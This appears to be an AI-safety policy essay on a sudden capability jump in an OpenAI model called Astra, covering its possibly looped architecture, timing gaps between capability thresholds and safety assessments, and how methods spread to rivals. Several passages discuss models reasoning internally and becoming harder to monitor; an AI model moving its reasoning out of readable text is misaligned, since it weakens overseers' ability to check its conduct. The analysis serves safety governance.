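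OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first expressing doubts about it publicly. It could move this quickly partly because it had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A developer without that earlier work would probably have needed longer.

### What caused Astra's gains

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's improvement came from its architecture. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth" (cited in Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). A model with this design, also known as a looped transformer, passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation on each word without more parameters.

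OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, points out that this could describe a looped model or one with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks looping is likely, but mainly credits better training methods and data for Astra's performance.

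Published research also suggests a modest effect. Raschka describes a study of looped and ordinary models with similar computation per word, which estimated that the looped models needed about 7–18% less training compute to reach the same loss. That is an efficiency gain of at most 1.2-fold, far below the reference case.

There is some evidence for a larger change. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, tested models on tasks without letting them write out their reasoning. By the post's measure, Astra could handle tasks about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. This is consistent with Astra doing more of its reasoning internally, but the post acknowledges that the result doesn't prove anything by itself.

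OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra is good evidence of how a developer responds when a model crosses a threshold before safeguards are ready. But training compute may well have grown too, so it isn't an established case of a sudden capability gain without more compute.

### Crossing two thresholds in one run

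A model can get much better at one dangerous skill without getting better at others. Astra reached only one new level, remaining at High for biology and chemistry and below High for AI self-improvement. Its hacking scores rose sharply, but it did no better than Sol at predicting which altered viruses would assemble properly, and it scored slightly lower on an outside test of knowledge about human pathogens.

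A jump could still carry a model past two thresholds for the same capability. Suppose the last assessed model was just under the lower threshold, and the upper one takes five times as much effective compute to reach as the lower one. At Anthropic's illustrative pace of ninefold growth a year, the developer would have almost nine months between the two thresholds. In the reference case, the new model passes the lower threshold on day 9 and the upper one on day 45, about five weeks later.

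The full assessment could then understate the model's capabilities. It tests the checkpoint from day 36, which is above the lower threshold but below the upper one. By the time the result arrives on day 66, the model in training has been above the upper threshold for three weeks. A developer that assumed the result still applied would start building safeguards that were already too weak.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy partly dealt with this problem. Anthropic could skip a tier of safeguards if a model required it, and while upgrading a model's protections, it had to run a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need the next tier. If that assessment took another month, from day 66 to day 96, it would finish six days after the main training run ended. The developer would do better to assume on day 66 that the model had passed both thresholds and impose the strictest limits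 on access until it knew more, since it can easily lift those limits later.

A developer can't use safeguards that nobody has designed. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It still promised to specify the safeguards for a threshold before training a model that reached it, but a developer surprised by a jump in capability wouldn't know that the deadline had passed. Version 3 of the policy sets out safeguards only for the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund. This is reasonable if models pass one level at a time. If a model crossed two levels at once, the developer would have to design the upper level's safeguards while holding a model that already needed them.

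### When the method spreads

When one developer pauses, it protects people only from that developer's models. If the gain came from a better method, other developers may soon have it too, including some with weaker safeguards. A method is also harder to protect than model weights, because stealing weights requires copying a very large file, while an employee who changes jobs can simply remember the main idea of an architecture.

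Looping was public long before Astra. Raschka traces the idea to a 2018 paper and describes recent open models that use it, including one released in July 2026. If looping did contribute to Astra's abilities, OpenAI's safeguards could not keep others from using it. Rivals would still have to match the rest of OpenAI's training, and those with much less compute would reach the same abilities later.

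*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's fear of "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals believed a rumour that OpenAI had gained an advantage by moving reasoning out of readable text, they might copy the approach and go further than OpenAI had. Their models would then become more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, though Pachocki attributes the broader decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture.

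The first developer to make a sudden gain may have little time before others match it. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, about four months after OpenAI introduced o1. Four months is long enough to improve filters and isolate research systems, but Anthropic took up to 20 months to put its ASL-3 protections in place. A developer that finds a dangerous jump could also use its lead to warn governments and help defenders fix vulnerable software, which would reduce the harm from other developers' models as well as its own.
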